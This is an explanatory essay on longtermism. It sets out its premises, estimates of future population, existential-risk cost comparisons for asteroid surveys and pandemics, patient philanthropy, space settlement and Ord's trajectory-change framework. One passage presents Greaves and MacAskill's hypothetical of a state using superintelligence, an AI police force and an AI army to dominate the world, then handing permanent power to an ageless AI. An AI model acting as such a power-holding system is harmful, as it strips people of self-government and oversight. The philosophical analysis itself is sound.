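# Which priorities longtermism commits its holders to: existential risk, AI and value lock-in

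## What does longtermism claim?

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral priorities of our time. "Long-term" here means at least centuries, and usually thousands or millions of years. The view is associated with academic philosophy and with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to work out how an individual can best help others. Longtermists disagree widely about what people should do as a result.

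The idea behind longtermism is older than the word. Derek Parfit closed *Reasons and Persons* in 1984 by arguing that if a nuclear war killed everyone, the greatest loss would be the trillions of lives that could have followed. He returned to the thought in 2011, writing that people now live during "the hinge of history". In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) built on Parfit's remarks and related work by Nick Bostrom, aiming to treat the question at length and systematically, as he thought moral philosophers should. He argued, without great confidence, that what matters most, in expectation, is doing what is best for the general course along which humanity's descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. William MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" in 2017, as Katie Steele recounts in The Conversation, and his 2022 book *What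 We Owe the Future* introduced it to general readers. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) brought together supporters and critics in *Essays on Longtermism*, a 608-page Oxford volume, and asked, among other questions, which priorities the view recommends and how revisionary those are.

### The three premises

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill bases his case for longtermism on three claims: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives better. Bykvist, in a review of the book, calls these claims innocent-looking.

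One premise of longtermism is that future people count, meaning that the date of a harm or benefit does not in itself change how much it matters. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) ask the reader to choose between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years, with no other consequences either way. They think one should clearly save the two. Economists prefer a pound today to a pound in ten years because people expect to be richer by then, and an extra pound does less for the rich. Pain does not become less bad as people get richer. The premise still allows giving extra weight to one's own family or contemporaries. It also leaves open whether creating additional happy people is good in itself, a disputed question in population ethics on which some longtermist priorities depend.

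Nobody knows how many people will live in the future, so longtermists use an expected number, calculated like the expected value of a lottery ticket. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3. Nearly all such tickets pay nothing, but the average over many draws is £3. Greaves and her co-authors suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so a hundred quadrillion people would live in that time. A 0.1% chance of this outcome adds a hundred trillion people to the expected number, more than ten thousand times the number alive today.

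In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) point out that a 50% credence in there being no future people would only halve the expected number of future people, whereas a 1% credence in a vastly larger civilisation can multiply it a hundredfold. This asymmetry matters for every argument that relies on the expected number, which would still be enormous even if an early end were quite likely.

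The *ex ante* value of an option is its value judged on the evidence available when someone chooses it, and it is usually measured by expected value. Suppose a government pays for a telescope survey that finds no asteroid heading for Earth. The survey saved nobody, but it may still have been the best purchase available, just as a fire extinguisher can be worth buying for a house that never burns. Greaves and MacAskill state their thesis in terms of ex ante value and leave room for measures other than expected value. This caution is reasonable because expected value can let a minute chance of an enormous benefit override a near-certain benefit of ordinary size. Philosophers call this worry fanaticism, and Greaves and MacAskill count it among the weakest points in their case.

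The claim that people alive today can make future lives go better needs more defence than the other two. Almost anything a person does alters the distant future, but it is hard to alter it in a direction one can foresee. Greaves and colleagues compare history to a golf ball that gusts of wind blow around a putting green. While the ball is on the turf, it rolls back and forth, and no one could forecast what difference a nudge now would make an hour later. If the ball drops into a hole, it stays there. They call being in the hole a *persistent state*, and they argue that history has persistent states too, of which human extinction is the clearest example. Someone who can change the odds of landing in one such state rather than another can predictably affect the far future without being able to forecast much else about it.

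### A key priority, or the most important one

Greaves and MacAskill distinguish longtermism, the view that the long-term future is *a* key priority, from *strong longtermism*, which they sum up in the words "impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today". A finance minister could accept longtermism by holding that protection against engineered pandemics, for the sake of people centuries away, is among a government's leading duties alongside schools and hospitals. She would not have to say which comes first. People often call this position weak longtermism, although Greaves and MacAskill define no "weak" version, according to the EA Forum's page on the subject.

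"Most important feature" is vague, and Greaves and MacAskill replace it with something more exact. Axiology is the part of ethics that deals with what is better or worse, and their *axiological strong longtermism* makes two claims about "the most important decision situations facing agents today":

- "Every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future."
- Every option that is near-best overall also delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future.

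The far future starts at some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years after the decision. Benefits are measured from a baseline in which the money or time is wasted, and an option is near-best if it achieves most of the benefit of the best available option. Suppose a donor can fund one of two programmes. The first does 10 units of good in the next hundred years and 5 afterwards, while the second does 2 in the next hundred years and 1,000 afterwards. Only the second is near-best overall. It is also near-best for the far future, where nearly all its value arrives. If the important choices look like this, a donor could find the near-best options by examining only their long-run effects, at least as a first step.

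Greaves and MacAskill claim that the good available in the far future is many times larger than the good available in the near term, though they deny that the near-term good is small in absolute terms. Their thesis covers fewer choices than its name suggests. They have in mind a society or an individual spending money with no restriction on the cause, and a person choosing a career. The thesis could be true even if far-future effects mattered little to every other choice. In the first version of the paper, Greaves and MacAskill (2019) made a broader claim about "a wide class of decision situations". Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, call the strong thesis simply "longtermism", so a reader who moves between papers has to check which claim is meant.

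### What is best and what is required

*Deontic* claims are about what people ought to do. *Deontic strong longtermism* holds that, in the same important situations, "one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future", and one whose benefits are much larger in the far future than in the near future. What someone ought to choose depends on the evidence they have, or should have.

For consequentialists, who think the right act is the one with the best consequences, the axiological thesis implies the deontic one. For everyone else, the deontic thesis does not follow from it alone, because an act can be best without being required. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond and fetch her football. Wading in would be best, since her joy would outweigh the nuisance of ruined clothes, but the passer-by does nothing wrong by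 staying dry. If the child herself is drowning, he must go in, because the stakes are larger relative to the sacrifice.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that one ought to choose a near-best option when far more good is at stake, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and the act breaks no serious moral constraint. They say that decisions about giving and careers meet these conditions. The argument is most persuasive for a donor who has already decided how much to give, since she sacrifices little by redirecting the gift. They admit that the argument is less clear about how much she should give in total, or how much of its budget a society should devote to the far future. They also deny that it would permit atrocities, because serious constraints, such as those against killing, may hold however much good is at stake.

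One objection is that a tiny improvement in each person's prospects cannot create a duty, however many people share in it. Greaves and MacAskill reply with cases where the expected benefit to any one other person is tiny but the duty seems real, such as a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. They concede in a footnote that none of their cases involves passing over identified people whom the agent could have saved. A donor who chooses to help future generations instead of present patients may be passing over such people.

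A person can accept the axiological thesis and reject the deontic one. She would think protecting the far future is the best use of spare money, and admire those who spend theirs on it, but deny that people who give to a local hospice instead act wrongly. Beckstead defends only a thesis about how good it is to shape the far future, and leaves aside how much the present generation must sacrifice for it.

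### Extinction, existential catastrophe and trajectory change

Longtermists write a lot about extinction, but it is only part of their subject. In this literature, extinction means the end of humanity and of any successors that matter morally as much as humans do, whether or not those successors belong to the same species. *Existential catastrophe* is broader. Bostrom's definition, which Beckstead adopts, covers both premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for desirable development. An existential risk is a risk of either.

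A stable world dictatorship shows why the broader term is useful. Greaves and MacAskill imagine an authoritarian state that is the first to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, and uses its lead to dominate the world. An AI police force prevents rebellion, and an AI army removes any chance of a coup. Before he dies, the ruler hands power to an AI system that has his goals and does not age. Humanity survives under this regime, and its population might be far larger than today's and spread across many planets. But if the regime never ends and its subjects live wretchedly, or far less well than people otherwise would have, most of the future's potential value is lost.

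That example depends on the dictatorship being permanent. A world dictatorship that fell after two centuries would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered its prospects. If a regime that everyone had good reason to think permanent collapsed by sheer luck, whether it counted as an existential catastrophe would depend on whether one judged by the prospects at the time or by how things turned out.

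The future can also go somewhat better or worse for a very long time without a catastrophe. Beckstead describes the world's development trajectory as a rough summary of how the future unfolds, which one can picture as graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time. Thomas Edison's light bulb moved the world along its path a little faster, since somebody else would soon have invented one. Beckstead calls a shift in the path itself a *trajectory change*. The United States Constitution is an example, because its framers could easily have written something else and later generations have found it hard to change. Beckstead hopes that teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might also produce a trajectory change.

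He uses the term broadly enough that averting an existential catastrophe counts as an extreme trajectory change. A narrower sense works better for comparing the aim of saving civilisation with the aim of improving it. In this sense, a trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs. The boundary remains rough because "drastic" is a matter of degree.

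### From a claim about value to a list of causes

None of these theses specifies a cause to prioritize. The longtermism entry at PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, distinguishes the view from the claim that preventing human extinction is particularly valuable. It notes that longtermism can be true without that claim, because what is best for the long-term future may be improving the lives of later generations.

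Longtermism supports a recommendation such as "fund asteroid defence" only with several further premises. The first is a value judgement that a future with people in it is better than one without them. The gain must also persist, which means that humanity must not be about to die out from another cause. The effect must be predictable enough to justify a rough estimate of how much the spending lowers the risk. Finally, the alternatives, including research and saving the money for later, must be worse. A person can deny any of these premises and remain a longtermist. For example, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley grant that extinction would not be so bad on some views about creating new people, but they advise those who hold such views to focus on the values of advanced AI systems instead of giving up strong longtermism.

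Beckstead's ranking of factory farming depends heavily on one empirical belief. He says that reducing suffering on factory farms would be extremely important by ordinary standards that give animals' interests full weight. He ranks it much lower, relative to other work, because he believes it does very little to shape the far future. Someone who thought that a society's treatment of animals would influence its descendants' values for millennia could accept his whole thesis and still rank the cause higher than he does.

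Greaves and MacAskill use malaria bednets as their benchmark for what money can achieve within the next hundred years. They accept that their argument doesn't rule out bednets also being the best way to make the far future go well. But they think this unlikely, because it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best use of money for one purpose were also the best for a very different one.

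## How does a large future lead to a short list of causes?

Longtermists usually get from the size of the future to particular causes by a route that Greaves and Tarsney call the standard argument. It starts from *technological existential risks*, which are existential risks that arise from advanced technology, whether or not that technology exists yet. In outline, it runs:

1. Technological existential risks are worryingly high. Nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI are the main concerns.
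2. Society could reduce these risks significantly, for example by working to avoid war between great powers, preparing for pandemics, making AI systems safer and regulating dangerous technologies.
3. An existential catastrophe would destroy humanity's whole future, which could last for millions or billions of years. Even a tiny reduction in the risk therefore has enormous expected value.
4. Nearly all of that value lies more than a century ahead.
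5. So the far-future benefits of reducing these risks are far greater, in expectation, than anything the same resources could achieve within about a century.

Some other kind of project might do even more good than risk reduction, but Greaves and Tarsney infer that most of its benefits would then lie in the far future too.

Greaves and MacAskill base their near-term benchmark on the assumption that bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 of a life. They admit that a more speculative project might do better within the century, and they leave out work on factory farming because including it would require comparing the interests of different species. They note that the funder Open Philanthropy struggled to find better ways of helping people in the short term, despite trying hard.

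The evidence that the risks are high is mostly expert judgement. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) collects several estimates for this century, including about one in six from the philosopher Toby Ord and a median of 19% from people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. People who attend such conferences probably worry about catastrophe more than most, and there is no record of past human extinctions to check their estimates against. But the argument still works with much lower figures if the future is large enough.

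### How many future lives?

Greaves and MacAskill consider six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry. In the table, 10¹⁴ means 1 followed by fourteen zeros, or a hundred trillion.

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species lasts | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
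| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The smallest scenario has the most evidence behind it. Mammal species last between half a million and six million years on average, and the United Nations expected the world's population to level off near ten billion by 2100. The larger scenarios require people to settle space, or computers to support conscious minds, and nobody knows whether either will happen. Greaves and MacAskill reply that there is no known scientific obstacle to them, so it would be overconfident to rule them out.

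Even a small chance of a very large future greatly raises the expected number of future lives. If someone gives a 0.01% chance to people filling the Milky Way, their expected number must be at least 10³², almost regardless of what they think about the other 99.99%. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates roughly 10³⁰, or 10²⁸ on very pessimistic assumptions about the more expansive scenarios. For comparison, about 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

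Greaves and MacAskill don't want their case to depend entirely on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, so they use three estimates of the expected number of future beings. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they think is lower than any reasonable estimate. Their low estimate of 10¹⁸ would follow from a one-in-a-billion credence in the Solar System scenario without digital minds, and no credence in any larger scenario. Their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

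Greaves and Tarsney give 10¹⁶ future lives as a typical lower-end figure and say that only about 10⁸ of them fall within the next hundred years, or 0.000001% of the total. The 10⁸ looks like a slip, since more babies than that are born each year. With 10¹⁰ lives per century, as in Greaves and MacAskill's table, the share is 0.0001%, so nearly all the value at stake would still lie in the far future.

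A harder problem is that these totals depend on humanity surviving long enough to reach them. Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad objects that catastrophe could strike in any of those ten million centuries. The risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving them all. Bostrom's sum is correct if 10¹⁶ is the number of lives we should *expect* once the present danger is past, but not if it is only the number Earth could hold in the best case.

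The premise that risks are high therefore counts against the premise that the future is vast. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity could expect to survive about four more centuries, with forty billion lives. At 1% per century, it could expect about a hundred centuries and 10¹² lives, which is still a hundredth of the restricted estimate. Longtermists who accept both premises usually believe that the risk will fall sharply if we survive the present period, a hypothesis known as the time of perils. They need not be confident of this, because even a modest chance of lasting safety keeps the expected number of future lives high. But that number then depends largely on how likely lasting safety is.

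### Why extinction lasts

Even a vast future would be irrelevant to a choice made today if the effects of that choice faded or cancelled out over time. Greaves and MacAskill call the claim that effects do this the "washing-out hypothesis", and accept that it is true of some decisions. A choice can still have lasting effects if it changes which persistent state the world enters. This requires at least two such states, one much better than another. The world must not have entered any of them yet but might do so in the foreseeable future, and people must be able to change the odds now.

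Human extinction would almost certainly be permanent, because nobody would be left to reverse it and humans are extremely unlikely to evolve again. To have a reason to prevent it, someone only needs to know that it would leave no people in the year 5000, and to think it would be better if there were some.

Preventing extinction greatly affects the far future only if humanity's survival also persists. If a war will kill everyone in 2100 anyway, stopping a pandemic that would have killed everyone in 2050 gains humanity fifty years instead of a million. Greaves and MacAskill believe that survival is persistent because they expect humanity to last a very long time, so a critic who doubts their estimate of future lives can also doubt that survival is persistent.

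To show why extinction is special, Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. As The New York Review of Books recounts, he guessed that most people would see the greater difference between the first two. But he thought the difference between the last two was very much greater, because killing the final 1% would also destroy everything their descendants might have done.

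This comparison assumes that the survivors' descendants would at least partly make up the lost numbers. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept the ethics of the argument but dispute that assumption. Suppose a nuclear war killed half of all people and destroyed half of the world's factories, tools and buildings. Each survivor would have about as much capital as before, so wages would stay the same, and in standard economic models people would have no new reason to have more children. Every later generation would be half as large as it would otherwise have been. Per death prevented at the time, preventing such a war would therefore do as much for the long-run population as preventing extinction.

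Alexandrie and Eden examine three models of fertility, and the population reliably recovers only in the Malthusian one. In that model, natural resources limit the population, so survivors have more resources each, raise more children and eventually return the population to its earlier size. If social norms fix the size of families instead, the loss is permanent. In the third model, parents weigh their income against the time that children take up. A plague raises wages by making workers scarce, so parents give up more income when they spend time on children, and the population can end up even smaller than the deaths alone would have made it.

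Alexandrie and Eden use a calculation to show that other spending could compete with preventing extinction. They combine about $5,000 of bednets, enough to save one life, with about $40,000 of capital for each person saved, which keeps the ratio of capital to people the same. If the population stays larger by the same proportion forever, and the future holds 10²⁴ lives, each $100 adds about 275 billion lives. They don't recommend this spending, and they warn that the result requires their model of fertility to hold indefinitely.

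The figure also assumes both that the future population will be vast and that its size depends on how many people are alive today, and these assumptions fit badly together. Estimates as high as 10²⁴ come from asking how many people the Solar System or the galaxy could support. If people ever fill that space, resources will limit their number, as in the Malthusian model, and the size of today's population will make little difference to the total. Alexandrie and Eden's point is stronger if the population never reaches such a limit, because a catastrophe short of extinction could then make it permanently smaller.

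### The asteroid survey

Asteroid defence is the easiest case to calculate, because astronomers can track asteroids and estimate how often they hit the Earth. Most longtermists don't rank it highest, because they generally think natural risks are much lower than technological ones. Spending on asteroid defence can therefore remove less risk.

NASA began the Spaceguard Survey in 1996 to find asteroids that might hit Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had tracked more than 90% of the nearby asteroids at least one kilometre across. Greaves and MacAskill base their estimate of its value on the rarer asteroids of ten kilometres or more. They assume that an impact by one of these would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that with enough warning, efforts to deflect the asteroid or stockpile food would lower that chance by a twentieth. They conclude that the survey reduced the risk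 of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for every $100 spent.

They do not state the chance of an impact they used, but it follows from their other numbers. The survey cost 710,000 times $100, so in total it reduced the risk by about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing this by 1% and then by 5% gives a chance of impact of about 1 in 1.4 million. If that is the chance over a century, an asteroid of this size hits Earth about once every 140 million years.

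Multiplying the reduction in risk per $100 by the number of future lives gives the expected number of lives that $100 saves. This is 500 million on the main estimate and 500 on the low estimate. On the restricted estimate it is 0.05, only twice the near-term benchmark.

Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, also calculates the value of the survey, putting its cost at $70 million and its coverage at about 95% of nearby asteroids over one kilometre. He generally thinks that longtermism applies to fewer decisions than its supporters believe, but he grants that it may have been true of this one. His stated inputs are:

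- an impact by an asteroid of this size once in every 6,000 centuries
- a one-in-a-million chance that such an impact would cause extinction if nobody had detected the asteroid
- 10¹³ future lives, the bottom of a range that goes up to 10⁵⁵

From these inputs he calculates a cost of about $7 per expected life. The same figure appears in an earlier version of the paper, *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad, 2021). But the inputs give a cost of about $42,000 per life, because multiplying 10¹³ lives by 1 in 6,000 and then by one in a million gives about 1,700 lives, at a total cost of $70 million. Leaving out the 1 in 6,000 gives exactly $7, although a footnote in both versions says that the calculation includes it.

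The correction changes the result on his most conservative estimate. At $42,000 per life, the survey was about a tenth as cost-effective as bednets. It would match bednets if the future held about 10¹⁴ lives, and with 10¹⁸ lives the cost would fall to about 42 cents per life. On the restricted estimate, the corrected cost is $4,200 per life, while Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply $2,000. These results are reassuringly close, given that the two calculations use different asteroids and different chances of extinction.

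Thorstad's calculation also equates finding an asteroid with surviving it. He notes that if we had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of using the warning successfully, the cost per life would be a thousand times higher. That would be $7,000 on his figure and $42 million on the corrected one. Some people fear that the technology for deflecting asteroids would be more dangerous than the asteroids.

Further spending on asteroid detection would achieve much less than the original survey did. Greaves and MacAskill put the remaining chance of a collision with a ten-kilometre asteroid at 1 in 150 million over the next hundred years, and estimate that finding any that are left would cost up to $1.2 billion. Each $100 would then save 300,000 lives on the main estimate and 0.3 on the low one. On the restricted estimate it would save 0.00003 lives, and the same amount spent on bednets would save more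 than 800 times as many.

### Pandemics

For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill rely on a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. It estimates the chance of a pandemic causing human extinction within a century using three methods, whose results range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. It also estimates that spending $250 billion on stronger health systems would reduce this chance by at least 1% in relative terms. Greaves and MacAskill exclude the method with the highest results, which has known flaws, and average the other two to get a risk of about 1 in 22,000.

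Reducing a risk of 1 in 22,000 by 1% lowers it by 1 in 2.2 million. At a total cost of $250 billion, each $100 lowers the risk by about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶. Greaves and MacAskill round the resulting numbers of lives up slightly. The table compares the expected lives saved by $100 in each of their cases.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
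| The original asteroid survey | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |

If there are 10¹⁸ future lives, pandemic spending saves so many more lives than bednets that the exact risk hardly matters. Even at a risk of 1 in 600,000, each $100 would save about seven lives. With 10¹⁴ future lives, pandemic spending does slightly worse than bednets, though changing almost any input could reverse the order. Greaves and MacAskill describe the $250 billion as a very cautious figure because it pays for broad improvements to health care rather than measures aimed at the worst pandemics, so more targeted spending might do better.

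Thorstad objects that later risks reduce the value of preventing extinction now. He takes Millett and Snyder-Beattie's model, in which ten billion people live on Earth for up to a million years, and adds a constant chance that something else wipes them out. Under one of the two methods that Greaves and MacAskill keep, the cost of saving a year of life was $18 to $50 in the original model. If the spending reduces pandemic risk in this century alone, the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000 when the total risk of extinction is 20% per century, and to $1,800 to $5,000 when it is 1%. Thorstad puts the cost for the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life, much less than in either case.

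His calculation covers only the Earth-bound future and assumes that the risk never falls. A longtermist can avoid its conclusion by giving some credence to a safe civilisation that spreads through space, but that credence then supplies nearly all of the expected benefit. Greaves and MacAskill also claim that strong longtermism holds on their restricted estimate, which assumes no space settlement. This claim depends on their estimate for AI safety, for which they say there is no hard quantitative evidence. Neither pandemics nor the remaining asteroids support the claim.

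### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney accept the standard argument for the sake of discussion and ask how much it would establish. Their answer is *minimal longtermism*, the claim that it is extremely important, for reasons to do with the far future, that key decision-makers direct significantly more resources to technological existential risks. These decision-makers are philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers.

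Longtermism may recommend only a few kinds of action. Every example in the standard argument, such as funding research on AI safety, aims directly at reducing a technological existential risk. The argument would still work if no other action available today would significantly improve the far future in expectation. A longtermist who wants to reform schools or speed up economic growth for the sake of distant generations needs a further argument that the benefits would last.

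The argument may also apply to only a few decisions. It concerns donors who can support any cause, people choosing what to work on, and governments setting budgets or regulating a few technologies such as AI and biotechnology. Most people rarely face such decisions. For example, the argument gives a nurse no reason to think about the next million years when she plans her shift.

Finally, longtermism may call for only a modest amount of money. The estimates are for an extra $100 spent at roughly the present level of funding, and each additional dollar usually achieves less as spending grows. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a dollar spent on finding the remaining large asteroids would reduce extinction risk by less than a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on the original survey did. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that once the world spent, say, 2% of its output on well-chosen work on technological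 risks, further spending might do less good than the best near-term projects.

*Expansive longtermism* goes further in each respect. It holds that many different kinds of action greatly improve the far future, and that effects on the far future mainly determine which option is better in nearly every decision nearly anyone makes. It adds that this will probably remain true for at least several decades, even if more than half of the world's output goes to projects designed to benefit the far future. Greaves and Tarsney think that expansive longtermism may be true, but that the arguments for it are much more speculative. A person can accept one part without the others, for example by believing that there are many ways to help the far future while doubting that the far future matters to most everyday choices.

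## Which other ways of helping the far future could qualify?

Any other project has to beat the near-term benchmark, which Greaves and MacAskill put at 0.025 lives saved per $100, but it does not have to be the best thing a longtermist could fund. Greaves and Tarsney expect any project that beats the benchmark to be the best choice for somebody, since better ones may already have enough money or be out of that person's reach. They also see value in testing several promising approaches, even if one looks much better at the start.

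Anything that reliably lowers the risk of extinction can easily beat the benchmark. A billion dollars spent on bednets would save 250,000 lives. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, another billion-dollar programme would match this if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 400 million. Nobody could measure such a small effect, so the argument for a project has to come from a believable account of how it would change the far future and why the change would last.

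### Lowering existential risk indirectly

Research on AI safety deals with a technological risk directly, but other work could lower such risks indirectly. For example, a war between great powers could turn nuclear, and Greaves and Tarsney mention several ways to make one less likely. These include calming regional conflicts that might draw in larger states, and protecting democracy in the great powers, because democracies are less likely to fight each other.

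Improving health systems is another example. More than half of the world's countries fall short of the minimum standards in the International Health Regulations. Bringing them all up to standard would help doctors detect a pandemic early wherever it began. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that this would cost $250 billion. Greaves and Tarsney find the case for it convincing, although it does slightly worse than bednets on the restricted estimate.

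Better forecasting could give governments more warning of new dangers. If there were more professional forecasters, and institutions used their work, people might better predict when advanced AI will arrive, who will build it and how fast it will then improve.

The main objection is that many of these fields are crowded. Peace and good schools bring large benefits now, so governments and charities already spend heavily on them, and an extra dollar may achieve very little. Greaves and Tarsney accept that an extra dollar spent on some of these aims may do less good than one spent on bednets, even counting its effect on existential risk. But few people work on long-range forecasting, and many health systems in poor countries are badly short of money. Greaves and Tarsney conclude that longtermists have a highly plausible case for giving at least some of these aims higher priority.

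### Investing now to give later

A donor can also help people in the far future through patient philanthropy, which means investing money for a long time, perhaps centuries, and spending it on good causes later. Suppose that $100 earns 5% a year after inflation for a hundred years, while the cost of saving a life rises by 3% a year. The fund grows to about $13,150 and the cost of saving a life rises from $4,000 to about $77,000. The money then saves 0.17 of a life, about seven times the benchmark. Waiting does more good as long as the fund grows faster than the cost of doing good.

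Greaves and Tarsney cite Philip Trammell's argument that donors save too little. If most donors prefer to see results soon, the donors in a given field will together save less than they would if they cared equally about every generation. Someone who does care equally can then improve matters by saving more.

A lot can go wrong with a fund over a century. Future people may have fewer urgent needs, a government may seize the money, or the managers may lose interest in the founder's aims. In the example above, a 1% chance each year of losing everything would give the fund a 37% chance of surviving and reduce the expected benefit to about two and a half times the benchmark. Greaves and Tarsney reply that such risks are reasons to save less, but not to save nothing. They think it very plausible that more long-term saving would be an improvement at present, when donors do so little of it.

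This is a much smaller advantage than the standard argument claims for reducing existential risk, and it disappears if the cost of saving a life rises as fast as the fund. A fund that paid out after fifty years would also count as a near-term project, so it would raise the benchmark rather than beat it. The fund is useless if humanity dies out first. Greaves and Tarsney note that its managers might do the most good by spending it on the existential risks people face by then.

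### Faster economic growth

Economic growth would make future people richer without anyone having to choose what the money is for. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that faster growth today could leave people better off at every later date, which would add up to an enormous benefit over millions of years.

Greaves and Tarsney are not convinced that speeding up economic growth qualifies. Beyond a certain income, more wealth seems to add little to people's wellbeing, and the Earth can support only so many people at once. If total welfare eventually levels off, faster growth brings the plateau sooner but doesn't raise it. A country that becomes rich in 2090 instead of 2100 has ten better years, followed by the same centuries of wealth it would have had anyway.

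Growth might also make humanity safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that it would shorten the time of perils, so humanity would spend fewer years at high risk. Greaves and Tarsney find this inconclusive, because growth could also increase the risk. For example, the danger from advanced AI might depend on the values of the governments and companies that dominate the world when it arrives. If those values are slowly improving, faster growth would increase the danger by bringing AI before they had improved as much.

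### Settling space

The argument about a plateau is weaker if people leave the Earth. The expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach, so an earlier start would increase the amount of space humanity could ever settle. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) put the loss from each year of delay at 0.00000002% of the reachable universe, or one part in five billion, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the working paper behind their chapter.

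That fraction is tiny, but the future it applies to may be huge. If 10²⁴ people would otherwise live across those galaxies, starting a year earlier would add 200 trillion lives. Spending a billion dollars on an earlier start would match spending it on bednets if it brought the start forward by a twenty-fifth of a second. The calculation assumes that humanity will reach other galaxies and that spending today affects when it does. A base on the Moon might not change the date if the obstacle is a technology that nobody will develop for another thousand years.

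Bostrom claims that it matters more whether humanity settles space than how soon. Extinction would lose us the whole reachable universe, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about as much as avoiding fifty million years of delay. But humanity might survive and still choose to stay on Earth. Greaves and Tarsney suggest making this less likely by designing laws that make settlement attractive to every country, or by encouraging favourable portrayals of it in popular culture. On the broad definition, never leaving Earth could itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would achieve only a tiny part of its potential. Some work on space settlement would therefore count as reducing existential risk.

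Greaves and Tarsney conclude that space settlement is very probably another project that could plausibly beat the benchmark. In their view, the projects with a fairly robust case generally reduce technological risks, and space settlement and patient philanthropy are the most plausible exceptions. They are very uncertain about attempts to permanently improve moral values or political institutions, partly because it is unclear what would make the improvements last.

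### The value of the future as an area

Doing more good than bednets is a much lower standard than doing as much good as preventing extinction. Ord compares such different projects in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* by graphing the value humanity produces at each moment against time. For a classical utilitarian, this value is all the happiness in the world at that moment minus all the suffering. The area under the curve, from now until humanity's end, is the value of the whole future, which equals the curve's average height multiplied by its duration.

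The method works for any theory on which value adds up over time, but not for the view that the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives is what matters, because on that view the value of one century depends on all the others. Ord also gives a year in the distant future the same weight as this one.

He describes four simple ways of changing the curve permanently:

- An *advancement* moves it to the left, so that humanity reaches every later stage sooner, for instance by a year.
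- A *speed-up* compresses it, so that humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.
- A *gain* raises it by the same amount at every moment.
- An *enhancement* raises it by the same percentage at every moment.

Suppose that humanity now produces 1 unit of value a year and will last another million years, with an average of 8 units a year and a final level of 10. The whole future is then worth 8 million units. The table applies Ord's formulas to this case, to a future that lasts twice as long, and to one with twice the average and final levels. Today's level is 1 unit in all three cases, and the larger results for speed-ups are rounded.

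| Change | Formula | First case | Twice as long | Twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year, fixed end | (final level − today's level) × 1 year | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| Advancement of one year, end also a year sooner | −today's level × 1 year | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Speed-up of 1%, fixed end | (final level − average level) × duration × (1 − 1/1.01) | 20,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Speed-up of 1%, end also sooner | −average level × duration × (1 − 1/1.01) | −79,000 | −158,000 | −158,000 |
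| Gain of 0.01 units a year | 0.01 × duration | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | 0.01 × average level × duration | 80,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |

Speed-ups with a fixed end date and enhancements become more valuable both when the future is longer and when it is better. The value of a gain depends only on how long the future lasts. The value of an advancement depends on how good the final years are, but not on whether humanity lasts for a million years or a billion. This is because a one-year advancement skips one year at today's level and, if the end date stays the same, adds one year at the final level, while everything in between happens earlier.

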